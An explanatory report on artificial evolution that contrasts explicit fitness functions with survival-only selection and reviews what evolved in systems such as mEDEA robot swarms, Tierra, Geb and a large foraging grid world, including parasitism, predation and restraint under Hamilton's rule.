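# Fitness functions in artificial evolution and the traits that survival-only selection produces

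## What is a fitness function, and what is survival-only selection?

Artificial evolution runs the process Darwin described on programs or robots instead of living things. A population of programs acts in some setting, some of them leave copies that differ slightly from the originals, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Engineers use it to find designs that are hard to write by hand, such as a steady gait for a legged robot. Biologists use it as a model system, because a simulated population is far easier to control and measure than a wild one.

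The idea is about as old as the digital computer. John von Neumann was working out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s, as Taylor recounts in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014). In the 1960s, researchers in the United States and Germany developed three separate versions of evolutionary problem-solving. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, the three developed separately for about fifteen years and were seen as one field only in the early 1990s.

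Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, hold that evolution can happen in any medium, biological or not, where replication, variation and selection occur together. It needs agents that differ (variation), copies that resemble their originals (inheritance), and differences that affect how long an agent lasts or how many copies it leaves (selection). When all three conditions hold, traits associated with success become more common, whether or not anyone intended them to.

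An agent is a program, or a simulated or physical robot, that acts in an environment. Its genome is the set of numbers or instructions it passes to its copies. A mutation is a small random change to a genome, and a generation is one round of living and copying. In most of the work on behaviour, the agent's controller is a neural network, a web of simple units that turns sensor readings into actions by multiplying them by adjustable numbers called weights. The genome is then mostly a list of weights, and it can be short. One of the robot controllers described below has only 72 weights.

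### Scores and worlds

A fitness function is a rule a designer writes to score agents on how well they meet the designer's goal. The program uses the scores to choose which agents to keep or copy. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses. Similarly, a researcher who wants a walking robot can score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, then breed from the highest-scoring controllers.

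Two decisions hang on that score, and they are easy to run together. Parent selection decides which agents the program copies. Survivor selection decides which agents remain in the population. Eiben and Schoenauer point to the essential difference: a program can choose the same parent many times over, but at the replacement step an individual either stays or disappears for good. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) has a typical set-up. Each generation holds 150 small networks. Every network first practises a task, and the program then averages its reward over 100 fresh attempts. The top 15 become parents. Only the best two stay, and offspring replace the other 148. So thirteen of the fifteen parents leave descendants and vanish anyway. (Whatever a network learned during practice vanishes too, because offspring inherit the weights from before the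 learning.)

The alternative is to compute no score. Agents live in a simulated world where food, memory or processor time is limited, and those that survive long enough and gather enough of these resources leave copies. An agent's implicit fitness is its success at leaving copies. An observer can count the copies afterwards, but the program never uses the count. Survival-only selection is selection by implicit fitness alone. Anything the designer puts on top of that, such as a task, a bonus for novelty or a penalty, is an added criterion. Selection on two or more criteria is multi-objective selection, whether the designer sums them with weights or keeps them separate.

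*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a large world of this kind, a grid that can hold more than 60,000 agents. Each agent has to collect water, energy and biomass, and every action uses a little water and energy. Reproducing is one of these actions, and it succeeds only if the agent has gathered enough resources to give a child its starting supply. The child appears in the cell behind its parent, with a copy of the parent's weights with a little random noise added. Parent selection and survivor selection still happen, but as events in the world. An agent becomes a parent by accumulating biomass, and it leaves the population when its health reaches zero.

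The formal description of this world shows what "no fitness function" means. The usual model for several learning agents in one environment is the stochastic game, which consists of sets of agents, states and actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. Bejjani and colleagues replace the reward function with a population function, Γ(sₜ), which takes the state at time t and returns the agents then alive and their parents. This is enough to determine births and deaths, and the model includes no other quantity to maximise.

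It would be a mistake to think that any experiment about survival belongs on this side of the line. A designer can also make survival the thing that a fitness function measures. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) does so with the formula

F = 0.9 × min(f) + 0.1 × mean(f)

where f is the proportion that survives in a trial and each genome goes through 20 trials. The heavy weight on the minimum punishes a single bad trial, and F reaches 1 only with perfect survival in all twenty. About 5% of more than 2,000 runs produced agents that managed it. Survival is the only goal in this experiment, and yet it is not survival-only selection. The agents do not reproduce in their world. A program outside it reads their scores and makes the copies, so a trait that helped an agent to multiply would have nothing to act on.

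Fitness functions and survival-only worlds are better thought of as two ends of a range than as separate categories, because somebody always designs the world, including its food, its dangers and what actions use up. In the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues, agents take more damage as they age, so none lives forever. Agents can attack those in front of them, and a dead agent's resources drop where it stood, which makes killing a way to eat. Each of these rules influences which traits evolve, even though none of them scores the agents.

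Researchers disagree about how much more creative evolution becomes without a fitness function. Thomas Ray, whose Tierra was an early world of self-copying programs, argued that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection. Taylor thinks the situation is more complicated, because removing the fitness function does not by itself let new kinds of interaction evolve. In Polyworld, another early system, agents could move, turn, eat, mate, attack and do a couple of other things, and evolution could not add to that list. Some researchers go further and hold that the programmer must always fix part of the reproduction process in advance. Taylor thinks this depends on how the world represents the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The disagreement matters because much of this work was done in the hope of achieving open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that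 keeps producing new forms.

Robot experiments provide direct evidence that the environment contributes to selection. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews two decades of experiments in which evolution runs on the robots themselves while they operate. One research group changed only the availability and value of energy and got a range of different behaviours. Another changed how easily robots could transmit their genomes, which shifted the balance between the pressure from the environment and the pressure from the task. The review concludes that selection pressure comes from both the environment and the designer's objective, if there is one, and that the two can oppose each other.

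### The mEDEA algorithm

The clearest model of survival-only selection is an algorithm for robot swarms, mEDEA (short for "minimal environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation"). Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, proposed it for robots that have to cope in a place their designer knows nothing about, where nobody can write a sensible fitness function beforehand. A fuller account, with trials on physical robots, followed from Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*. Every robot runs the same loop, and no central computer oversees it:

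1. The robot loads a genome into its controller. The first genome is random.
2. For a fixed lifetime (400 time steps in the main simulations) it moves as the controller dictates. All the while it broadcasts its genome, with the weights unaltered, to any robot within a short radio range.
3. It stores the genomes that it receives from others in a list.
4. At the end of the lifetime it deletes its own genome, however well or badly that genome did.
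5. It picks one genome from the list at random, with equal chances for all, mutates it by adding a small random number to each weight, and empties the list. The mutated genome drives the next lifetime.

A robot that met no other robots has an empty list, so it stands still and listens until one comes past. In the version with energy, a robot that runs out of energy halts, and its genome is lost.

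Selection acts through which genomes get into the robots' lists, because each robot then draws from its list at random. Suppose a genome reaches several robots, and robot j ends its lifetime with nⱼ different genomes in its list. Robot j has a 1/nⱼ chance of drawing this genome, so the genome's expected number of successors is the sum of 1/nⱼ over all the robots it reached. If every list holds four genomes, the expected number is 1.5 for a genome that reached six robots and 0.5 for one that reached two. That difference compounds over the generations. A robot that avoids walls, stays charged and keeps running into others spreads its genome to many lists, while one that spins in a corner or runs out of energy a quarter of the way through its lifetime reaches few.

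Selection disappears when all N robots in a swarm meet each other. Each genome is then in N − 1 lists, and each list holds N − 1 genomes, so by the same calculation every genome has exactly one expected successor. Good genomes have no advantage over bad ones, and the population drifts at random. Bredeche and colleagues had this problem with twenty small physical robots in an arena of 2.8 by 2.3 metres, where any robot could meet all the others within a lifetime. They restored selection pressure by limiting each list to the first 17 genomes received, which favours robots that meet others quickly.

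A genome thus has to keep its robot running and spread to other robots. These demands can conflict, since food may be far from the other robots.

To test whether the pressure is strong enough to matter in practice, Bredeche and Montanier staged battles between generations. They drew ten generations at random from a finished run, took one genome from each, and copied each genome into ten robots to make a swarm of 100. They then switched mutation off, ran the usual random picking for another 100 generations, and counted the copies of each genome at the end. The later paper reports that, over more than a thousand battles, genomes from late generations survived better than genomes from early ones, both in a world without energy needs and in one where robots had to find food. This is good evidence of real adaptation. A rise in the number of active robots would have been weaker evidence, because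 it relies on the assumption that the researchers were measuring the right thing.

Small changes to mEDEA move it along the range. *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (2018) uses a version in which each robot calculates how well it is doing relative to its neighbours, and genomes with higher values are more likely to be drawn from the list. Robots still have to meet for a genome to spread. Other variants select on task performance. One of them, MONEE, handles several tasks at once, according to *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015).

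### Two senses of "survival-only"

"Survival-only selection" can mean two things, which can favour opposite types of agent. For example, a population might contain equal numbers of two types, A and B. At each time step, a type A agent survives with probability 0.95 and leaves 0.05 copies on average, while a type B agent survives with probability 0.80 and leaves 0.30 copies on average.

If agents make their own copies, each type's population is multiplied every step by the sum of its survival probability and the average number of copies each agent makes. For type A this is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00, so its population holds steady. For type B it is 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10. If the two types start in equal numbers, B outnumbers A after 50 steps by 1.10⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1. A's agents live longer, lasting 20 steps on average against 5 for B, but B grows faster because its agents leave an average of 1.5 copies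 over their lifetimes, compared with one for A.

In a variant with one rule changed, agents no longer copy themselves. When one dies, the program replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, regardless of type. Births then increase both types in the same proportion, so only the difference in death rates changes the ratio between them. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, at every step, and after ten steps A outnumbers B by about 5.6 to 1.

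The ratio would be the same with no births. Of 1,000 agents of each type, about 599 As and 107 Bs would remain after ten steps. Philosophers of biology call this case "selection by survival" and discuss it mainly in the debate over the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its physical environment form a system that generally behaves in ways that benefit life. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) call selection by survival almost a tautology, since it amounts to saying that whatever survives has properties that let it survive. They think it starts to explain something once the surviving things also change over time.

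Researchers in artificial evolution nearly always use "survival-only selection" in the first sense, survival together with reproduction, and the term has that meaning throughout this report. A short-lived agent that copies itself quickly may do better under this kind of selection than a cautious, long-lived one, so the name is a little misleading. In mEDEA, every robot deletes its genome at the end of each lifetime, so staying alive helps a genome only by giving it more time to spread.

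### Selection, behaviour and wanting

An evolved agent's behaviour can differ from what selection favoured in its ancestors, and both can differ from what the agent wants, if it wants anything. The "two suns" experiment by Bredeche and colleagues shows how large these differences can be.

They put between 10 and 80 simulated robots in an empty arena with a "sun" at one end. The sun supplied no energy or other benefit, but each robot could sense its direction and distance. Every 50 generations the sun vanished and reappeared at the opposite end. The researchers examined one run for each of 213 combinations of swarm size and radio range, and judged the outcomes by eye. The robots settled on moving towards the sun in 59% of these runs and away from it in 8%. A fifth of the runs ended in extinction. With swarms of 50 or more, 85% of the runs ended with all the robots heading for the sun.

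Selection in this arena favoured leaving copies, which required robots to meet. The robots evolved to go to the sun, because a landmark that every robot can sense makes a good meeting place. This behaviour doesn't establish that they were after light or warmth, as an observer who didn't know the algorithm might well conclude, or that they wanted to reproduce, as someone who knew it might say.

The physical robots make this easier to see because their controllers were so simple. The networks had no intermediate layer, so sensor readings multiplied by weights set the movement directly. They had no place to represent meetings, copies or survival. The sun-followers tended to have similar values for the weight linking the sun's direction to the robot's turning. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, an experimenter moved the sun after about 23 minutes. The number of active robots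 fell from 19 to 14, then recovered to 18 as the swarm slowly gathered at the new spot. A rule for steering toward a landmark is enough to explain this behavior, even though it looks purposeful.

The field's vocabulary can blur the distinction. Bredeche and colleagues call the pressure to survive "extrinsic motivation" and the pressure to spread "intrinsic motivation", but both terms describe pressures on genomes, not states of a robot. "Altruism" needs the same care, because evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. A robot that leaves food uneaten, reducing its genome's spread and benefiting its neighbours, is an altruist in this sense even if nothing in its controller could count as concern for them.

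## What evolves when survival is the only test?

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist by training, built Tierra in the early 1990s to study evolution outside life on Earth. Its organisms are short programs in a block of memory, which he called the soup, that holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the system gives each processor a small slice of computing time in turn. Processor time and memory stand in for energy and space in nature. When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but a program that keeps generating errors moves up the queue, which adds mild selection against faulty code. Random bit flips supply the variation.

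In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes starting every run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. This ancestor only copies itself. It finds the markers at its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves that much free memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as an independent program. The first copy takes 839 steps of processor time. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 descendants fill the soup and the reaper starts killing programs.

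If all programs get equal slices of processor time, shorter programs finish copying sooner, so selection favors them. Programs shrank until they could get no shorter, at 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others. The 22-instruction program copies itself in 146 steps, which makes it 5.75 times as efficient as the ancestor. In one very long run, a 36-instruction program evolved a copying loop that moved three instructions on each pass instead of the ancestor's one, so it spent less time on the overhead of looping. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling.

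The other way to save time was to use another program's code. Programs in Tierra cannot write to one another's memory, but they can read and run the code in it. They find their own routines by searching for the nearest matching marker, a pattern of four do-nothing instructions, and the search can continue past the program's boundary. A single flipped bit in the ancestor can turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 and produces a 45-instruction child with no copying routine. The child can't reproduce alone, but next to an ordinary program it runs that program's copying routine and copies itself almost twice as fast as its host, because it is only about half as long.

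These parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. They did their hosts no direct harm except by competing with them, and could not replace them. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, so they generated errors and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. Parasites also kept communities varied. Ray started a soup with hosts of twenty different lengths, and after 30 million steps only eight lengths remained. When he added one type of parasite to the same mixture, sixteen remained, including the parasite's.

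Hosts then changed in response. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite and dominated the soup for long periods. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite got round the resistance, but fourteen other programs of that length failed to invade the same host. The hyper-parasites were a more drastic response. They were 80 instructions long, and one differed from the ancestor in 19 places. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control. It overwrites the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, and from then on the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

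That drove the parasites extinct and left a community of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions took over, and these could reproduce only when a similar program lay just before them in memory, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Ray thinks this cooperation evolved because it allowed programs to be shorter. It also made them vulnerable to 27-instruction cheaters, which sat between the cooperators and captured control as it passed. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he'd had no idea all these types would appear.

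In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, Channon and Damper (2000) argue that evolution in Tierra had to invent less than the list suggests. They point out that flipping one bit turns the ancestor into a parent of parasites, and flipping a different one produces a host that both resists parasites and takes over their processors. Four-bit markers make such accidents easy, whereas more complicated programs would need longer markers that random changes would rarely match. They also note that reports of new phenomena from Tierra had stopped. This is a fair objection to Tierra as evidence of open-ended evolution, but exploitation still spread as soon as a mutation made it possible, even though nobody had written it into the programs or rewarded it with a score.

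Whether programs shrink depends on how the system shares out processor time. When Ray made each program's slice of time proportional to its length, short programs lost their automatic advantage. Communities stayed at lengths of 80 to 89 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over within one or two million more steps. When longer programs got more than their proportional share, one run produced genomes of over 23,000 instructions.

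Genome growth could also wipe out a whole community. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, reports that two communities died out after their average genome grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Longer programs pick up more copying errors, and he suspects that in the end hardly any could produce a working copy. Each increase in length had presumably helped the programs that had it, but survival-only selection doesn't take into account a trait's later effects on the population.

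### Geb and Polyworld

Channon and Damper built their own world, called Geb, where the organisms are neural networks that move around. They preferred networks to programs because small changes tend to break a program but only slightly alter a network's behaviour. Geb is a grid of 400 squares, each with room for one organism. An organism can move forward, turn either way, kill whatever is in front of it, or try to reproduce with it. There is no food, and an organism is removed only if another organism kills it or a newborn takes its square.

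In every run, the first species to dominate consisted of organisms that turned in one direction while trying to kill and reproduce at the same time. Much of their success came from where offspring are placed. A child appears in the square beyond its parent's partner, if that square is empty. An organism that mates and then immediately kills its partner therefore keeps its child out of its own path and frees the partner's square. The spinning organisms also kept each other active, because networks in Geb take input from their neighbours' outputs.

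The next species to evolve, which the researchers call rebels, turned to face the spinners and held that direction while trying to kill and reproduce. The rebel network they examined took its input from the signals that spinners used to keep one another going. Activity counts suggest that more species followed, but by then the networks had become too tangled for anyone to work out what they were doing.

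Violence appeared in every run of Geb. This was probably unavoidable, because space is Geb's only scarce resource and killing is one of the two ways to free it. Polyworld also has food and energy, and its organisms behaved in more varied ways. Channon and Damper list grazing, foraging, following, fleeing and fighting back. They are not convinced that evolution produced these behaviours, since Polyworld's networks also learn during their lifetimes, and learning might account for most of them. Polyworld also starts with a makeshift fitness function, which stays on until the population can maintain itself by mating, and in some runs the population never could.

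### Foraging in a large grid world

Bejjani and colleagues avoided both problems. Their agents start with random weights and are never scored, and nothing an agent experiences changes its network. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the work, as saying that mutation is the only way an agent changes. When the researchers made the random noise in mutations ten times smaller than usual, agents could not develop new behaviour and populations tended to die out. Noise ten times larger also killed populations, because children no longer resembled their parents.

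Each network has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory, so an agent's actions depend only on its current sensor readings and some chance. The researchers gave all agents sensors for their own reserves and the contents of their own cell. They gave some agents a compass as well, and others both a compass and a view of the 7-by-7 patch of cells around them. They also varied the world from 64×64 cells with 128 starting agents up to 1024×1024 cells with 32,768. Runs lasted two million time steps, or until no agents were left.

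The foraging experiments took place mainly on a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. Agents need water, so they can live only in or near the sea. Biomass, which they need to reproduce, is found in both places, and the total amount never changes. Agents without a compass occasionally wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died. Each of these deaths moved biomass from the sea to the land, where agents could not use it. In a typical run on a 256×256 grid, the free biomass on land nearly doubled within 50,000 steps, and the last agent died at around step 185,000.

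The same deaths built up a large store of food for any agent able to walk inland, eat and return. In a matching run with a compass, some agents began to do this at around step 150,000, and by step 200,000 they had cleared the beach. The population then lasted to the end of the run. The researchers call these trips mining, and count a mining event whenever the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its previous peak. They ran four trials for each combination of sensors and world size:

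| Grid | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512×512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256×256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128×128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64×64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

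Because four trials per cell is a small sample, the team ran 192 more on the two intermediate sizes, 128×128 and 512×512, and found the same pattern. Populations in the smaller world died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger one, and mining arose about six times as readily in the larger world. A compass had a larger effect on mining, raising the rate at which it appeared about 35-fold.

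Walsman told John that size helps because a large population is less likely to die out from an early accident, which gives useful behaviour time to become established. Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 worlds of 512×512, 16 of 256×256 and 64 of 128×128, so that each group had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle ones, but much less reliably in the smallest. They conclude that scale changes the ecology itself.

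The comparison rules out simple averaging, but much of the benefit of size may still come from one successful miner's descendants spreading across the world, with no new kind of dynamics involved. A 512×512 world has the area of sixteen 128×128 worlds. If, for example, each 128×128 area has a 20% chance of producing a successful miner before its population collapses, the chance that at least one of sixteen does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. That miner's descendants can spread everywhere in a large world, whereas in sixteen separate worlds they can rescue only their own.

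The shape of the land also affected whether agents took up mining. On 512×512 maps, agents with a compass did so in all four trials on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three on a channel map and two around a lake. The researchers guess that on an island or an isthmus an agent can always reach water by walking straight east or straight west, and that no equally simple rule works on the other two maps.

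If that is right, mining may take no more planning than following the sun took for the robots under mEDEA. The agents' sensors measure how much water they are carrying, so an agent could complete the whole journey if its network linked a low reading to walking in one compass direction.

### Predation

Bejjani and colleagues ran their predation experiments in an ocean world, where water is everywhere. They switched on the attack action, which kills every agent in the 3-by-3 square in front of the attacker, and compared agents that could see with "blind" agents that had only a compass and their basic sensors.

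Sight improved foraging. On the 512×512 grid, sighted agents spent 26% of their time moving and 53% eating, while blind agents spent 42% moving and 40% eating. Sighted populations there were also more than twice as large as blind ones. On the largest grid, sighted populations averaged about 63,000.

Sighted agents also attacked less often and more accurately than blind ones. On the 512×512 grid, sighted agents spent 1.5% of their actions on attacks and made about 0.75 kills per attack. Blind agents spent 4.5% and made 0.38. The researchers describe the sighted agents' figure as a kill rate of about 75%, but one attack can kill several agents, so the figure is the average number of kills per attack, not the share of attacks that succeed. In two of the blind runs on smaller grids, this average was above one.

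Predation was a normal way to die in both the sighted and blind populations, so sight did not make the agents peaceful. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough chance of an agent being killed at any given step, about 1.1% in the sighted populations and 1.7% in the blind ones. At 1.1% per step, an agent would last about 90 steps on average even if nothing else could kill it.

The blind agents' results are harder to interpret, and the researchers warn against making too much of them. Some blind populations also had high kill rates, even on large grids, although these fluctuated much more over time. In the simulations, high rates sometimes occurred when agents had clustered in one place, where an attack in almost any direction would hit another agent. Sighted agents almost never formed such clusters, which may mean that they had evolved to avoid each other. Kill rates therefore can't be used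 to measure hunting skill. On the 128×128 grid, the blind agents that survived to the end attacked about as rarely as the sighted ones and killed at least as many per attack in most runs, quite possibly just because they were crowded together.

An experiment with weaker attacks gives a better indication of why predation evolved. On a 256×256 grid, the team halved the damage of an attack, so that one blow no longer killed a healthy agent. Sighted agents then evolved to attack less often, made fewer kills per attack and spent more time moving and eating, and their populations grew. Cutting the damage to a quarter strengthened these effects only slightly. Weaker attacks reduced how much an agent was likely to gain from attacking, while the agents' bodies and need for biomass stayed the same.

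### Too little energy and too much

In *Understanding Environmental Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm*, Steyven, Hart and Paechter of Edinburgh Napier University studied the effect of a world's harshness by simulating swarms of 50, 75 or 100 robots in an arena scattered with energy tokens. They varied the number of tokens from 0 to 1,300 and the value of each from 0 to 1,400, both in steps of 50, and ran every combination five times. Each robot started with 500 units of energy and used half a unit per time step, plus more when it moved or broadcast. A robot that stood still would therefore run out of energy within 1,000 steps of its 2,500-step lifetime.

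Their robots ran a variant of mEDEA that scores each robot against its neighbours, in this case on energy balance, so the experiment is not a clean case of survival-only selection. However, the score favours much the same traits as the environment does. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Improving survivability in environment-driven distributed evolutionary algorithms through explicit relative fitness*, Hart, Steyven and Paechter (2015) found that adding the score significantly improved on the original algorithm, so an environment too harsh for the scored version would probably be too harsh for the original as well.

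Steyven and colleagues found four outcomes, depending on how many tokens the environment held and how much energy each one gave. When tokens were few and low in energy, the whole swarm died within a few generations. Random controllers mostly make a robot spin on the spot, and a spinning robot with no token beside it starves before evolution can improve its controller. With a little more energy available, some robots survived to the end of the run but used more energy than they collected. In a narrow range of richer environments, robots collected about as much as they used, and in a large range of still richer ones, they collected more than they needed.

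The authors recommend the narrow band for further experiments because robots can survive there and still gain from behaving better. In richer worlds, they argue, there is too little selection pressure for new behaviours to evolve. This is plausible, but they support it less directly than their claim about harsh worlds, because they measured energy balances and did not test whether new behaviours failed to appear in richer worlds.

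The robots' median age was higher when the same total energy was divided among more tokens. Two points in the balanced band had equal energy, one with 200 tokens worth 1,150 each and the other with 1,150 tokens worth 200 each. In swarms of 100, the median age was 667 steps with the fewer, richer tokens and 1,059 with the more numerous ones. When tokens were few, robots also kept broadcasting to the same neighbours. The authors suggest they were travelling in small groups towards the same distant tokens. When tokens were plentiful, robots met new partners more often, as they would if they wandered more or less at random.

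When Bejjani and colleagues increased the starting supply of biomass in their grid world, mining became more reliable and extinction rarer. Abundance probably relaxed selection in the Napier swarms but not for long in the grid world, because only the grid world's population could keep growing. The Napier swarms could never exceed 100 robots, so the surplus persisted. In the grid world, agents multiply until they have used up the available resources. Populations that began with 128 agents and with 8,192 reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps. Extra food there soon leads to more competitors, which restores the selection pressure.

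### Which traits recur

Some form of economy evolves wherever agents' actions use up resources, from Tierra's shrinking programs to the sighted agents that moved less and ate more. What counts as economical depends on how much of a resource the designer makes each action use, which is why other Tierra runs produced long programs. Foraging and mobility evolve where agents must travel to reach resources. Tierra's programs evolved neither, because they receive processor time wherever they are. In Geb, movement also brought organisms into contact with mates and victims.

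The most striking recurring trait is exploiting others, which Tierra, Geb and the grid world all produced. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because designers gave two of the three an attack action and the third let programs run each other's code. Researchers are also more likely to describe a parasite or a predator than an agent that only grazes. The safest conclusion is that survival-only selection will produce exploitation if the world provides a means and the exploiter benefits. The weaker attacks in the grid world show that changing how much the exploiter benefits can reduce exploitation.

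Other traits depended heavily on particular features of a world. On the beach, long trips inland hardly ever evolved without a compass. In Tierra, cooperation appeared after the extinction of the parasites had left the soup full of near-identical programs. Spinning while mating and killing makes sense only under Geb's rules about where children appear.

None of these studies measured anything that could reasonably be called a value. They counted instructions, copies, kills, tokens and tons of simulated biomass, which describe what agents did or how well their lineages fared. To look for something like a wish to survive, a researcher would have to separate survival from the cues that normally accompany it, which none of these studies did. For example, miners that had evolved with the sea to the west could be put on a beach with the sea to the east. If they kept walking west until they died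 of thirst, selection had given them a habit of walking west rather than a wish to survive.

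## Does survival-only selection make agents selfish?

Survival-only selection could make agents selfish because they compete for limited resources, and those that gather more leave more copies. An agent that holds back leaves food for its rivals, so agents like it should become rarer, even if every agent would be better off when all of them held back.

Suppose 100 agents share a food supply, and any of them can take 10 extra units now, which leaves the group with 30 fewer units later. An agent that does so gains 10 units and bears a hundredth of the loss, 0.3 units, so it ends up 9.7 units ahead. If all 100 do it, each gains 10 units and loses 30. Biologists and economists call this the tragedy of the commons. The cheaters in Tierra fit the pattern, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has applied a similar argument to competing AI systems.

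The argument that survival-only selection makes agents selfish relies on a weak assumption, that any food an agent leaves goes to its rivals. Evolving populations consist of copies, which often live near one another. If the agent that eats the food carries the same genes as the one that left it, those genes may gain more than they lost.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when this happens. Let c be what an act of helping costs the helper and b what it brings the recipient, both counted in offspring, and let r be their relatedness. Helping spreads when

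r × b > c

or, put another way, when r is greater than c/b. Relatedness is measured against chance. At r = 0 the recipient is no likelier than any other member of the population to share the helper's genes, and at r = 1 it certainly shares them.

Suppose a helper gives up three offspring so that another agent can have four more, and their relatedness, r, is 0.25. The genes for helping gain 0.25 × 4 = 1 and lose 3, so helping dies out. If the helper gives up only one offspring for the same benefit, and r is 0.75, the genes gain 0.75 × 4 = 3 and lose 1, so helping spreads.

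Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested both of these combinations and 23 others on simulated robots. Each group of eight robots had to push food items to a white wall. One output of a robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item, worth c points, or split a reward of b points equally among the other seven. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its points. Because selection used an explicit score, the researchers could set the costs and benefits exactly.

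Cloning set the relatedness within each group. For a relatedness near 0.25, a group of eight robots held three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. The chance that two robots drawn from it are clones is (3×2 + 3×2 + 2×1)/(8×7) = 14/56, or 0.25.

The team ran 20 populations for 500 generations at each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but the amount came to vary widely between populations.

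The experiment nearly guaranteed this result, since the points added up and the cost and benefit of sharing an item stayed the same however many other robots shared. But it did test whether Hamilton's rule holds when genes lack the small, separate effects that his derivation assumes, and the rule still predicted the outcome. In about 59% of cases, the effect of a mutation depended on which version of another gene the robot carried, and many mutations changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter.

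The design made helping easier to evolve than it might be elsewhere, because robots helped members of their own group but competed with all 1,600 robots for places in the next generation. When relatives stay together and compete for the same food, helping one relative partly harms another.

### Restraint in a swarm with no score

Montanier and Bredeche (2011), in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, looked for restraint under survival-only selection. They simulated 100 robots running mEDEA, in which control programs spread by contact. Each robot used one unit of energy per step and stopped if it ran out. The arena held 800 food items worth up to 50 units each, and a robot's network determined how much of an item it took. The item then vanished and grew back after

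delay = (energy taken / 50) × maximum delay

With a maximum delay of 200 steps, a robot that took all 50 units removed the item for 200 steps, while one that took 10 units removed it for 40. The researchers tried 16 maximum delays, from 25 to 400 steps, and did 600 runs of 800 generations for each.

Restraint was measured as the energy a robot could have taken from an item and stored, minus the energy it did take, so a robot with a full battery got no credit for leaving food. When the maximum delay was below 100 steps, the robots took nearly all they could, and median restraint was close to zero. At 100 steps or more, they regularly left food that they had room for. As conditions got harsher, restraint stayed about the same, although fewer and fewer robots remained active.

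The regrowth formula explains some of this. An item can supply at most 50 units per maximum delay, whether robots take it in one large bite or several small ones, so 800 items can supply at most 40,000 units divided by that delay. At a delay of 100 steps, this is 400 units per step, four times what the swarm needs. At 400 steps, it is 100 units per step, exactly what the swarm needs, but robots get that much only if they eat every item the moment it reappears, which helps explain why many stopped. Restraint could not increase the total supply, but it made items reappear sooner, so a hungry robot was more likely to find one nearby.

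Whether the robots were altruists in the evolutionary sense is harder to judge, because the researchers measured how much energy the robots gave up, not how many copies of their genomes. A lifetime lasted 400 steps and a battery held 800 units, so a well-fed robot could leave food with little effect on how many copies it made. In the harshest settings, the typical robot took in barely more energy than it used, so leaving food probably did reduce that number.

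To test the role of relatedness, Montanier and Bredeche changed how a robot chose its next genome. It now drew three candidates from its list and took the one most similar to the genome it had just used, rather than picking one at random. They ran this version 200 times with a maximum delay of 200 steps and 200 times with a maximum of 400. Restraint roughly doubled in both cases, as expected from Hamilton's rule. The number of extinctions hardly changed, but fewer robots were active, so the extra sacrifice by individuals left the swarm worse off.

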